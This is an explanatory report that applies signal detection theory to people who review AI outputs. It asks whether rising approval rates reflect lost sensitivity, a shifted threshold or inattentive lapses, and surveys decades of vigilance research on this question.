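# Human Review of AI Outputs over Time: Lost Sensitivity or a Shifted Threshold

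## The question and the quantities that answer it

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect. The reviewer may read a model's code change, a classifier's verdict on a social media post, or an agent's request to run a command, and then approve it or object. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

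Reviewers tend to approve more outputs and catch fewer errors the longer they work. Psychologists have long studied a version of this effect, usually called the vigilance decrement. In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for brief, occasional targets missed more of them over time. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

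A reviewer who starts catching fewer faulty outputs may have become worse at telling them from sound ones. She may instead be as good at this as before but want more evidence before she objects, or she may have stopped looking at some of the items. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the usual records of a review queue are not enough to distinguish the three.

### What an approval rate leaves open

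A reviewer who handles 1,000 AI outputs a month might approve 740 in January and 870 in June, with the number rising every month. The AI system may have improved, leaving her less to object to. She may also have come to trust it, grown tired, or started clicking through the last hundred items on a Friday afternoon. The approval rate is consistent with all of these explanations because it counts both correct approvals of sound outputs and mistaken approvals of faulty ones.

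To explain the rise in approvals, the manager has to find out which outputs were faulty. Suppose an audit of the January items finds 100 faulty outputs, of which she flagged 80, and 900 sound ones, of which she flagged 180. Her hit rate (the share of faulty outputs that she flags) was 80%, and her false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that she wrongly flags) was 20%. If the AI system then improved until only 50 outputs in 1,000 were faulty, and she kept flagging at the same rates, she would approve 770. So part of the rise could come from the better AI system alone. But improvement in the system cannot account for all 870 approvals, because even if no outputs were faulty, she would approve only 800 at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Something about her decisions has therefore changed.

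### Two curves and a threshold

The standard tool for distinguishing lost sensitivity from a shifted threshold is signal detection theory, which dates from the early 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a foggy street at night. You hear something like footsteps, see a vague outline, and have to decide whether someone is there. The theory represents these cues together as a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be larger when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence of a person than an occupied one.

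An AI output gives its reviewer patchy evidence about whether it is faulty, such as an unfamiliar function call or a citation that looks slightly off. Plotting how often each strength of evidence occurs gives two bell curves, one for sound outputs and one further to the right for faulty outputs. In the standard version, both curves are normal distributions of the same width. Where they overlap, some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones, and the reviewer cannot separate them however carefully she decides. She can only choose a strength of evidence, called her flagging threshold, and flag every output that exceeds it.

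Every decision then has one of four outcomes:

- a hit, when she flags a faulty output;
- a miss, when she approves a faulty output;
- a false alarm, when she flags a sound output;
- a correct approval, when she lets a sound output through (textbooks call this a correct rejection).

In this report, the "signal" is a faulty output, and saying "yes" means flagging an output. Textbooks call an observer conservative if she wants strong evidence before saying yes, so a conservative reviewer is one who approves a lot. A high flagging threshold is therefore what a manager would call a loose approval criterion.

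Two quantities describe the picture. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from the positions of the threshold and the two peaks. A hit rate of 84% means that the threshold is one standard deviation below the peak of the faulty curve, and a false-alarm rate of 16% means that it is one standard deviation above the peak of the sound curve. The peaks are therefore two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2), and the threshold is halfway between them (c = 0). The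 value of c is positive when a reviewer leans towards approving and negative when the reviewer leans towards flagging.

Authors measure c from different points, which can make the same data look contradictory. Landy gives the example of an observer with 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal, which gives d′ = 1.17. Landy measures c from the peak of the no-signal curve and gets 0.385. Measured from the midpoint between the peaks of the signal and no-signal curves, c is −0.20. All values of c below are measured from the midpoint.

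### Four versions of the same reviewer

The table applies the formulas to the reviewer in January and to three ways she might have changed by June. In every row, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty.

| Case | Faulty outputs flagged (of 100) | Sound outputs flagged (of 900) | Approvals | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 180 | 740 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| June, higher threshold | 60 | 70 | 870 | 1.67 | 0.58 |
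| June, lower sensitivity, same c | 70 | 270 | 660 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| June, half the items approved unread | 40 | 90 | 870 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

If a reviewer raises her threshold but keeps the same sensitivity, she catches fewer faults and also flags fewer sound outputs. If she loses sensitivity while c stays constant, she again catches fewer faults, but her false alarms go up, and since most outputs are sound, her approvals fall. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same point about laboratory studies of attention: lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion both reduce detections, but the first raises false alarms and the second lowers them. A rising approval rate is therefore rather poor evidence that a reviewer has only lost sensitivity. She may have lost some sensitivity and raised her threshold too.

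Skinner and Giesbrecht also note that if false alarms are close to zero at the start, they have no room to fall, so a shift in the criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. False alarms are probably this rare in many review queues, because objecting to good work is embarrassing and slow.

Even a properly measured hit rate is not enough by itself. The teaching page *Signal Detection* compares two people who both catch 82% of signals but have false-alarm rates of 24% and 40%, which give d′ values of 1.62 and 1.17. A company that plants known faults in the queue and counts how many its reviewers catch would rate the two as equal.

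In experiments, c has shifted while overall performance stayed the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without any recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people who had no help, c was 0.19 lower for those given only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation with an explanation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Because the signal was a theme that was actually present, the lower threshold means that people were more ready to say "present", not that they were quicker to object to the AI system's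 mistakes.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define the signal as a flawed output, but their reviewers were five language models. The models judged restaurant recommendations, some containing a planted error. The researchers varied whether each recommendation came with an account of the recommender's own checks, and how elaborate that account was. Hit rates stayed above 99% even with long, confident accounts, but the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. A count of caught errors alone would not have shown this change, though hit rates this close to the ceiling also make d′ hard to estimate.

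### Lapses

Signal detection theory in its basic form does not account for the last row of the table, because the theory assumes that the reviewer looks at every item. A lapse is a decision made without inspecting the item, such as an approval clicked by reflex.

Suppose the reviewer reads half of her June items exactly as she did in January and approves the other half unread. Her sensitivity and threshold are unchanged on the items she reads, where she flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones. She flags nothing in the unread half, so her overall hit rate for the month is 40% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. With those rates, the formulas give a d′ of 1.03, down from 1.68, and a c of 0.77, up from 0. These values wrongly suggest that she has lost more than a third of her sensitivity and become more reluctant to flag outputs.

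Klein and Feltmate credit the idea to a 1963 review by Jerison and Pickett, who stressed the observer's decision whether to attend to the display at all. They agree that a stretch of inattention, which produces neither hits nor false alarms, would be hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

Collecting more yes-or-no decisions will not determine every quantity in a model with lapses. As Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, such a model has a sensitivity, a threshold, a lapse rate and a guess rate (how often the person says "yes" when not attending). The decisions yield only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which are too few to estimate four unknowns. In a queue where approval is the default, one can fairly assume that nearly every unread item gets approved, which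 removes the guess rate but still leaves three unknowns.

Lapses change which kinds of fault get through. An attentive reviewer makes most of her errors on borderline items, near her threshold, but when she is not looking, she misses blatant faults as often as subtle ones. If researchers know how obvious each fault is, they can plot the probability of flagging against obviousness, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. A change in threshold shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its upper end, because the reviewer misses even the most obvious faults in items she does not read.

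Gyles and colleagues raise another concern. Signal detection theory assumes that evidence comes in degrees, but in some tasks it hardly does. They mention experiments in which people judged whether one digit of a pair was even and the other odd. Errors in such tasks are more likely to be blunders or guesses than the result of noisy evidence, so an apparent fall in sensitivity may be spurious. Parts of AI review look similar, because a reviewer either opens a cited court case to check that it exists or doesn't.

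### Where the threshold ought to be

A higher threshold may not be a fault in the reviewer. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is, so a sensible reviewer adjusts their threshold when these change.

Let p be the prevalence, meaning the share of outputs that are faulty. The reviewer has some evidence x about the item in front of her. She should flag it if the expected cost of approving is greater than the expected cost of flagging, that is, if the probability that the item is faulty times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability that it is sound times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the faulty curve at x divided by the height of the sound curve. She should flag when that ratio is greater than

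β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two normal curves of equal width, with x measured in standard deviations from the midpoint, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply d′ times x. The best threshold is therefore

c = ln β / d′

Rarer faults raise β and push the threshold up. Costlier misses bring it down.

For example, a reviewer might have a constant d′ of 1.5 and do work where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. When 20% of outputs are faulty, β is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 and the best threshold is c ≈ −0.61, which strongly favours flagging. At that threshold, she catches about 91% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags about 44% of the sound ones. If the AI system then improves so that only 2% of outputs are faulty, β rises to 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 and the best threshold moves to c ≈ 1.06. Her hit rate at the new threshold is about 38% and her false-alarm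 rate is about 3.5%.

The reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones exactly as well as before, though a manager who saw her hit rate fall from 91% to 38% would probably conclude that she had burnt out. She is also doing the right thing given the costs. If a false alarm counts as one unit of cost, keeping her old threshold after the improvement would have led to fewer than two misses but about 436 false alarms per 1,000 outputs, at a total cost of about 453 units. With the new threshold, she misses about 12 faults and raises 34 or 35 false alarms, at a total cost of about 159 units.

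Approving all 1,000 outputs unread would mean 20 misses, or 200 units of loss by the same calculation. At a prevalence of 2%, the best possible use of the reviewer's judgment reduces that loss by only about a fifth, without counting her time. When faults are this rare, she has a reason to start skipping items, at least under these weights.

The best threshold, however, depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the best threshold at 2% prevalence is about −0.48, which gives a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. A hit rate of 38% would then be a serious failure. The two errors may also matter differently to the reviewer than to everyone else. She deals with the annoyed colleague after a false alarm, while the harm from a miss may come months later to somebody she has never met, so a threshold that is reasonable for her can be wrong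 for her employer.

The formula describes an ideal decision-maker, and people only approximate one. According to Landy, people typically move their threshold in the right direction when prevalence or payoffs change, but not as far as the theory recommends, and they choose poorly when one kind of item is very rare. A reviewer also has to learn the prevalence. If nobody tells her which of her approvals were mistakes, she will count the faults she missed as sound outputs and may overestimate the AI system.

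### From the laboratory to AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied this framework to the oversight of AI systems in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). They define effective oversight, which laws and guidelines call for, as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. They argue that this depends on people reliably detecting errors, and that it helps to separate how well people can detect an error from how inclined they are to report one given the evidence they perceive. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect either.

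Their paper counts unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones. There is usually a fact that settles whether flagging an output as inaccurate was a hit or a false alarm, but somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before the theory can be applied to unfair outputs. Two organisations with different standards could calculate different hit rates from the same reviewer's decisions on the same job applications. The paper is a conceptual argument, so it proposes a way to measure reviewers but doesn't establish what the measurements would show.

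Gaube and colleagues, who include Langer and Baum, build on this. In their framework, overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A shortage of cues limits sensitivity however hard she tries. They describe interpretation as depending partly on prior beliefs and on the perceived costs of errors and interventions, which are the same factors that set β. They add that a person also needs the authority and the means to act. In approval data, a reviewer who sees the fault but has no practical way to stop the output therefore looks the same as one who saw nothing.

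It is unclear whether regulators will ask for such measurements. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) anticipates a range of approaches to Article 14, from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works in a given setting. A checklist can establish that a trained reviewer exists, but an auditor needs outputs whose faults are already known to estimate d′ or c.

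### An afternoon or half a year

Here, "drift" means any lasting change in a reviewer's decisions, whatever its cause. It can happen within a session or over weeks and months, and evidence about drift on one of these timescales is weak evidence about drift on the other.

The classic vigilance decrement occurs within a single session. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. Observers can get worse during each session and still improve from day to day. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1961 symposium at which a participant reported that practice across days had increased correct detections and reduced false ones, and supposed that the observers had become more stringent. Donald Broadbent replied that more stringent observers would have made fewer correct detections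 too, and that practice had instead moved the signal and noise distributions apart.

Thresholds can also shift quickly. In Benk and Miller's experiment, which took about 35 minutes, people who received AI recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their thresholds between the ten training trials and the ten test trials. Time was not the only thing that changed, because only the training trials came with feedback. But people working without AI help also stopped getting feedback, and their thresholds did not shift.

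Over months, other things change too. Developers update the AI system. The easy faults disappear and subtler ones remain, which lowers measured sensitivity even if the reviewer's ability hasn't changed, because d′ depends on both the reviewer and the material she reviews. She learns the system's habits. Her employer may set targets, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance over critical engagement. A short rest doesn't reverse any of these changes. Comparing the same hour of the day across months helps separate this slower drift from drift within a session. If she approves more in the first hour of a June morning than in the first hour of a January morning, tiredness within the session is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

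The right remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs better information, more training or more time per item, and telling her to be stricter will mostly produce false alarms. One whose threshold has risen can already see the faults, so training her to spot them won't help. She needs accurate information about how common faults are and the consequences of missing them, or an easier way to object. Lapses call for changes to the queue, such as fewer items, breaks, or prompts that she cannot clear without reading. If her threshold moved because the AI system improved, it may be right to leave it where it is.

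## Laboratory watchkeeping: a dispute since 1963

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators could stay on duty before they began to miss things. He built the Clock Test, a simple stand-in for the radar screen, in which a person watched a six-inch pointer move round in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, compares the difficulty with proofreading, where a misspelling is easy to spot in a single sentence but a long text is harder to check.

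Mackworth's watchers missed more double steps as the watch went on, and other laboratories found the same with other displays. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. In demanding tasks, the fall can begin within five minutes.

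For about fifteen years, researchers mostly counted detections and paid little attention to false alarms. At the 1961 symposium on vigilance, Donald Broadbent explained that he had assumed false alarms were guesses, useful only for estimating how many hits were lucky. But in some of W. P. Colquhoun's studies, false alarms had risen and fallen with detections. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory then asked observers how confident they were in each report. The ratings did not fit the guessing model, and Broadbent suspected that observers were moving a threshold.

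Response times could not settle the dispute. People also respond more slowly late in a watch, but Klein and Feltmate note that either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter threshold should slow them down.

### Two papers, two answers

Two teams published signal detection analyses of watchkeeping in 1963 and disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that observers became stricter about reporting a signal over a watch, while their sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that sensitivity fell.

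Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not decline over time in Broadbent and Gregory's study, so there was no vigilance decrement to explain.

In Mackworth and Taylor's task, the signal was a brief pause in the smooth movement of a clock hand. Most conditions produced enough false alarms to estimate d′ properly, and it fell whether the task was easy (d′ near 3) or hard (d′ near 1). It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers had to pick the interval that contained the signal, so reluctance to say "yes" could not affect the score. This is good evidence against a pure threshold shift, but it doesn't rule out lapses of attention. An observer who looked away during the pause has to guess, which lowers a forced-choice score just as poorer discrimination does.

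Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the target was a slightly brighter flash. Observers answered "yes" or "no" to every flash and said whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in sensitivity (d′), and suggested that it might drop only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate doubt this, because the two teams' tasks overlapped in difficulty.

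In later experiments with brighter flashes as targets, Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity (d′) fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. She also compared her smooth clock with the stepping clock that Norman Mackworth had used, and sensitivity fell only on the smooth one. Lost sensitivity may therefore explain little of the vigilance decrement in his classic demonstration.

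In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds. The signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger, and the proportion of rows that were signals varied between 2% and 36%. When signals were more common, observers made more hits and more false alarms, so their thresholds were lower. (Klein and Feltmate write the opposite, but their plot of the data shows the threshold, c, falling as signals become more common.) Over the session, d′ averaged across conditions did not change, while the threshold rose a little, and more so when signals were rare.

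The psychologist A. Craig offered a reason for the rise. Observers often start a session expecting more signals than they will get, so at first they report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. Craig found support for this pattern in 30 published studies. On this account, observers adjust to the prevalence of signals much as an ideal decision-maker would, and some of the fall in detections comes from their false expectation at the start. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, add that Craig blamed poor training for the pattern and that one should not assume it in every vigilance task.

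By 1977, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had dozens of studies to draw on. He concluded that observers consistently adopted a stricter threshold as time on task increased. This shift explained at least part of the fall in detections in almost every study, and often all of it. Sensitivity was unlikely to fall with typical displays, and where researchers did find a significant loss, d′ fell by about 20%.

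### Fast events and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies sorted the published studies by two features of the task, and Parasuraman tested the result in 1979. The first feature was the event rate, the number of items, signals or not, that the observer must judge each minute. The second was whether each item contains everything needed to judge it, as in a "simultaneous" task such as looking for the longer of two lines shown together. In a "successive" task, the observer must compare each item with a remembered standard. Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls only when a successive task has a high event rate. Swets put the boundary at one event every 2.5 seconds, or 24 a minute.

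Parasuraman's main experiment used sounds, presented at either 15 or 30 a minute. In the simultaneous task, each event was a burst of noise, and observers listened for a tone inside it. In the successive task, each event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Observers rated their confidence after every event over three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, as expected from a rising threshold, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the fast successive task. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity again fell only in the successive task.

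The results fit the idea that a remembered standard fades or drifts when events come quickly. Klein and Feltmate are not sure that memory is the cause. In the successive task, signals and non-signals were nearly identical tones, and the nervous system may respond less and less to a repeated sound, including a slightly louder version of it. A tone inside a burst of noise would be less affected. Either way, Parasuraman's rule concerns only sensitivity, while the threshold rose in every kind of task.

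In 1995, Judi See and three colleagues challenged the view that sensitivity losses were a special case. Their meta-analysis covered 138 conditions from 42 studies dated 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period from sensitivity in the first and divided the difference by a measure of its error. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a decline. They concluded that people become worse at telling signals from non-signals in many situations besides fast successive tasks.

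The 0.73 expresses the decline relative to the variation left over when people are compared with themselves, not in units of d′, so a small but consistent loss can give a large effect. It is also an average over tasks with very different effects. See and colleagues separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from cognitive ones that use letters or digits. Between the slowest and fastest event rates, the predicted effect rose from near zero to about 1.0 in successive sensory tasks and to about 0.5 in simultaneous cognitive tasks. It fell modestly in simultaneous sensory tasks and successive cognitive tasks.

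### When there are almost no false alarms

A meta-analysis inherits any bias in the measurements it combines. In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many of these measurements could not separate sensitivity from the threshold. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms, and a higher threshold can then be mistaken for lost sensitivity.

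Suppose an observer judges 90 non-signals in each block. Her true d′ stays at 4, but her threshold rises by half a standard deviation. She will most likely make no false alarms in either block. Since z(0) is minus infinity, researchers have to replace the zero with a small number, commonly half a false alarm, or 0.5 in 90. The table uses that correction.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
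| Hit rate | 93% | 84% |
| Expected false alarms in 90 non-signals | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| True d′ | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Measured d′, with no false alarms observed | 4.04 | 3.54 |
| True c | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Measured c, with no false alarms observed | 0.52 | 0.77 |

The observer appears to have lost half a unit of sensitivity when she has lost none, and her threshold appears to have moved only half as far as it actually did.

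Many vigilance researchers use A′, an alternative to d′ that supposedly needs no assumptions about the shape of the two curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations from 2021 in which A′ fell whenever the threshold moved away from neutral in either direction, whatever the true sensitivity. A measure that added half a count to every cell of the data was much less affected.

A large study by Fernando Luna and colleagues, which compared people tested in the laboratory with people tested online, also provides direct evidence that the floor on false-alarm rates matters. They found a highly significant decline in A′ over the session, but when they divided the participants by initial false-alarm rate, the decline appeared only among those who had started close to zero.

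### Four-legged animals

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument with a task that produced enough early false alarms for a decline to be visible. Words appeared on a screen one at a time, and participants responded to any that named a four-legged animal, such as "cougar" or "llama". In each block of 100 words, one group saw 10 targets and 90 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "phone". The other group saw 10 targets, 80 unrelated words and 10 lures, which named animals without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". People often responded to lures by mistake, at least early on.

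When the researchers counted all the non-targets together, both groups became stricter and appeared to lose sensitivity. When they compared targets with lures alone, both groups still became stricter, but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. They concluded that many reported losses of sensitivity might instead be threshold shifts.

Fraulini and colleagues defended the older view. They argued that adding lures creates three overlapping curves, one each for ordinary words, lures and targets. An observer could then use two thresholds and would have three sensitivities to measure, so telling lures from targets is only one part of the observer's performance. They also objected that participants did the 12-minute task online, wherever they liked, and that a task about word meanings may not behave like one about brightness. They noted that near-zero false alarms distort measures of both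 threshold and sensitivity.

That last objection is correct, as the table shows, but it does not make the earlier findings more reliable. If both measures are unreliable near the floor, those experiments are poor evidence for either explanation. The objection about a short task is weak, since Fraulini and colleagues themselves cite a 12-minute task that produced a decrement. The point about three curves is more serious, because a person could keep her ability to separate llamas from lobsters while becoming worse at separating llamas from phones, though it is hard to see why she would lose the easier distinction first.

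Fraulini and colleagues also cited physiological evidence for resource theory, which holds that sustained attention uses up mental resources faster than a person can replace them. Blood flow to the brain slows during a vigilance task, and slows more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. But blood flow could also slow because the person has stopped trying or started daydreaming, so the slowing does not show which quantity in the detection model changed.

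Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment under supervision. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (2018), Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues tested 130 students in a quiet laboratory, without phones or watches, using the original words and instructions. Hits fell unevenly over the session, and the students' threshold became stricter by every measure.

The results for sensitivity depended on which measure and which non-targets the researchers used. Thomson and colleagues had found a sharp decline in A′ across all responses, which they regarded as an artefact, but in the laboratory both A′ and d′ rose. When targets were compared with lures, the online participants showed no significant change and the laboratory students improved, so neither experiment showed that people became worse at telling targets from lures. Lures also changed the task, as students who saw them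 caught fewer targets and found it more frustrating.

The psychologist Harry Jerison had worried about this kind of change decades earlier. Don Norman had suggested modifying vigilance experiments so that observers would make more false alarms. Jerison replied that rare false alarms might be part of what defines a vigil, and that an experimenter who increased them could end up studying something else. Anyone who plants lures in a working review queue faces the same trade-off between getting more false alarms and keeping the task unchanged.

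### Measuring the whole curve

Lapses remain a problem even when people make many false alarms. A newer group of studies therefore varied how obvious each signal was and fitted psychometric curves, which can separate lapses from changes in threshold and sensitivity. The lower end of the curve also gives an estimate of the guess rate.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani introduced the method to vigilance research in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They compared the first and last blocks of a visual task for 99 young adults and found evidence for all three explanations in the dispute. By the last block, participants had become stricter, lost some sensitivity and lapsed more often.

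The following year, Rafael Román-Caballero and two colleagues applied the method to existing data from 553 people, who had taken a test in which the signal was an arrow displaced slightly up or down from its usual position. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, they report clear changes in the threshold and the lapse rate but none in sensitivity. They proposed that McCarley and Yamani's task had required people to remember a standard, and that their memory of it had become less accurate but their perception had not. This is close to Parasuraman's 1979 explanation. It also means that "sensitivity" can fall because a person has forgotten what she is comparing things with, in which case showing her the standard again should help.

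McCarley and Yamani then joined Shannon Gyles for two online experiments, with 102 and 192 participants. In Gyles (2023), *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, people judged whether the gap between two small marks was wider than a set size. The researchers compared the first and last four minutes and found decisive evidence that people became stricter, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often when they lapsed. They found no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity.

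*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a later, larger experiment in which researchers used a similar task to try to provoke a loss of sensitivity. In it, 356 people judged gaps between marks against a background of moving visual noise. The trials came at 40 a minute, well above Parasuraman's boundary, and people had to compare each gap with a criterion value. If fast events and a demanding comparison reliably reduce sensitivity, it should have fallen here. The researchers found decisive evidence against any loss, and decisive evidence for stricter thresholds, more lapses and fewer positive guesses.

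They also reanalysed data from an earlier study, presumably the one from 2021, and found that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from a misspecified model. If a model omits something that affects the data, or gives it the wrong form, its other estimates are distorted. For example, if a model omits lapses, missed obvious signals flatten the fitted curve and lower the estimated sensitivity. The only psychometric-curve result that favoured a sensitivity loss is therefore now weak evidence for one.

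These findings are hard to reconcile with resource theory, which predicts that an exhausted observer will see less clearly. They fit better with Craig's account of changing expectations, combined with a growing tendency to respond without thinking. However, the evidence comes from a small family of tasks, most lasting about 12 minutes. Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to conclude that sensitivity never declines in any vigilance task. They want researchers to repeat the sorting of tasks that Parasuraman and See began, using measures that floor effects and lapses cannot distort.

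### Silence as an answer

In most watchkeeping tasks, the observer responds only when she sees a signal. If she doesn't respond, she may have looked and seen nothing, or her attention may have wandered. Two experiments from Barry Giesbrecht's laboratory suggest that this ambiguity could affect whether researchers conclude that observers lost sensitivity or shifted their threshold.

Both used a stream of images in which the signal was an image that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. Skinner and Giesbrecht had recommended this kind of task because detections decline within about three minutes, so researchers can produce the decrement several times in one session. They also suggested ways to raise the false-alarm rate, such as changing the instructions or the rewards.

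In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people respond only to the longer images, which made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. Over time, sensitivity (d′) fell and the threshold (c) rose. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people label every image as short or long. The threshold rose by about 0.07 per five-minute block, while the change in sensitivity was small and not significant. People also failed to give either label more often as time went on, but these omissions did not cause the threshold shift.

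Lapses in attention could explain the difference. In the first experiment, a lapse produced no response, which counted as "short", so more lapses would look like lower sensitivity and a higher threshold. In the second, the researchers could identify many lapses from missing answers.

However, the experiments also differed in other ways, including pace. Ordinary images lasted 800 milliseconds in the first and 1,640 in the second, so people judged about 70 images a minute in the first and 36 in the second. On Parasuraman's account, we would expect more trouble at the faster rate. Both reports are conference posters, and an experiment that changed only the response rule would be more convincing than a comparison between them.

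### Numbers instead of flashes

Most of this research concerns brightness, loudness, size or position. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley's study of cognitive monitoring, the source of the model of lapses and guesses described earlier, is closer to reviewing because the evidence lies in what the symbols mean. The researchers asked people to imagine they were watching a computer network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. Malicious sets made up 20% of the total, and people pressed a key when they thought they saw one.

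No single number was enough to answer the question. A person who used only one of the four numbers could reach a d′ of at most 1, since the averages are 20 apart and the standard deviation is 20. Averaging all four halves the random variation and raises the limit to 2. Errors therefore came from noisy evidence, as signal detection theory requires, even though everyone could read the digits clearly.

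Over 12 minutes, the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the 180 people in the analysis each fell by only about one percentage point. In the fitted model, the estimated share of trials on which people lapsed rose from 5% to 7%, and they became less likely to guess "malicious" when they lapsed. But they also became better at estimating the average, as the random error in their estimates fell from 8.7 to 8.0. This implies that d′ rose from about 1.51 to 1.56 on the trials when they were paying attention.

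The threshold did not move, although it does in nearly every sensory experiment. Gyles and colleagues suggest that this was because the instructions gave people a dividing line of 500, with normal activity averaging below it and malicious activity above it. People could remember "500" in words, whereas an observer judging brightness has to remember a vague impression and learn by experience where to draw the line. If that explanation is right, a written standard might steady a reviewer's threshold. This remains a guess, because the experiment did not compare people with and without the instruction.

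Other studies with digits have found much larger changes. In a 2019 study by Claypoole and colleagues, the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. This may be partly because signals made up at most 2% of items, compared with 20% in the study by Gyles and colleagues. Joel Warm and colleagues found in 1984 that detections fell over time when people applied a simple rule to pairs of digits but rose when the rule was more complex, although a later team could not reproduce the rise. It would be hard to predict from these studies whether a given person checking symbols would get worse, stay the same or improve.

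### From flashes to code and text

The most obvious difference between a code reviewer and Mackworth's watchers is that the reviewer controls the pace. In the experiments, each item appeared for a fixed time, often under two seconds. A reviewer who spent four minutes on each change in January and two in June would gather less evidence about each one, and her measured sensitivity would fall even if her eyesight, knowledge and concentration were as good as before. She would not be lapsing in the strict sense, because she would still look at everything. An experiment that fixes the viewing time cannot detect this kind of decline.

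A review queue also usually requires an answer for each item, so it resembles Skinner and colleagues' second experiment more than their first. But when their participants failed to respond, the missing answer was visible. A reviewer who has stopped reading can still click "approve", and her lapse is recorded as an ordinary decision.

Parasuraman's rule gives some reason to expect that careful readers will keep their sensitivity. Nobody reads 24 code changes a minute, and below that rate the rule predicts a stricter threshold without a loss of discrimination. But in the meta-analysis by See and colleagues, slowing the events down did not reduce the predicted loss in two kinds of task, one of which was successive and cognitive. Code review is cognitive because code consists of symbols, and it is often successive because the reviewer has to compare the code with a remembered account of what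 the program should do. Neither prediction is secure, because many of the underlying measurements may suffer from the near-zero false-alarm problem.

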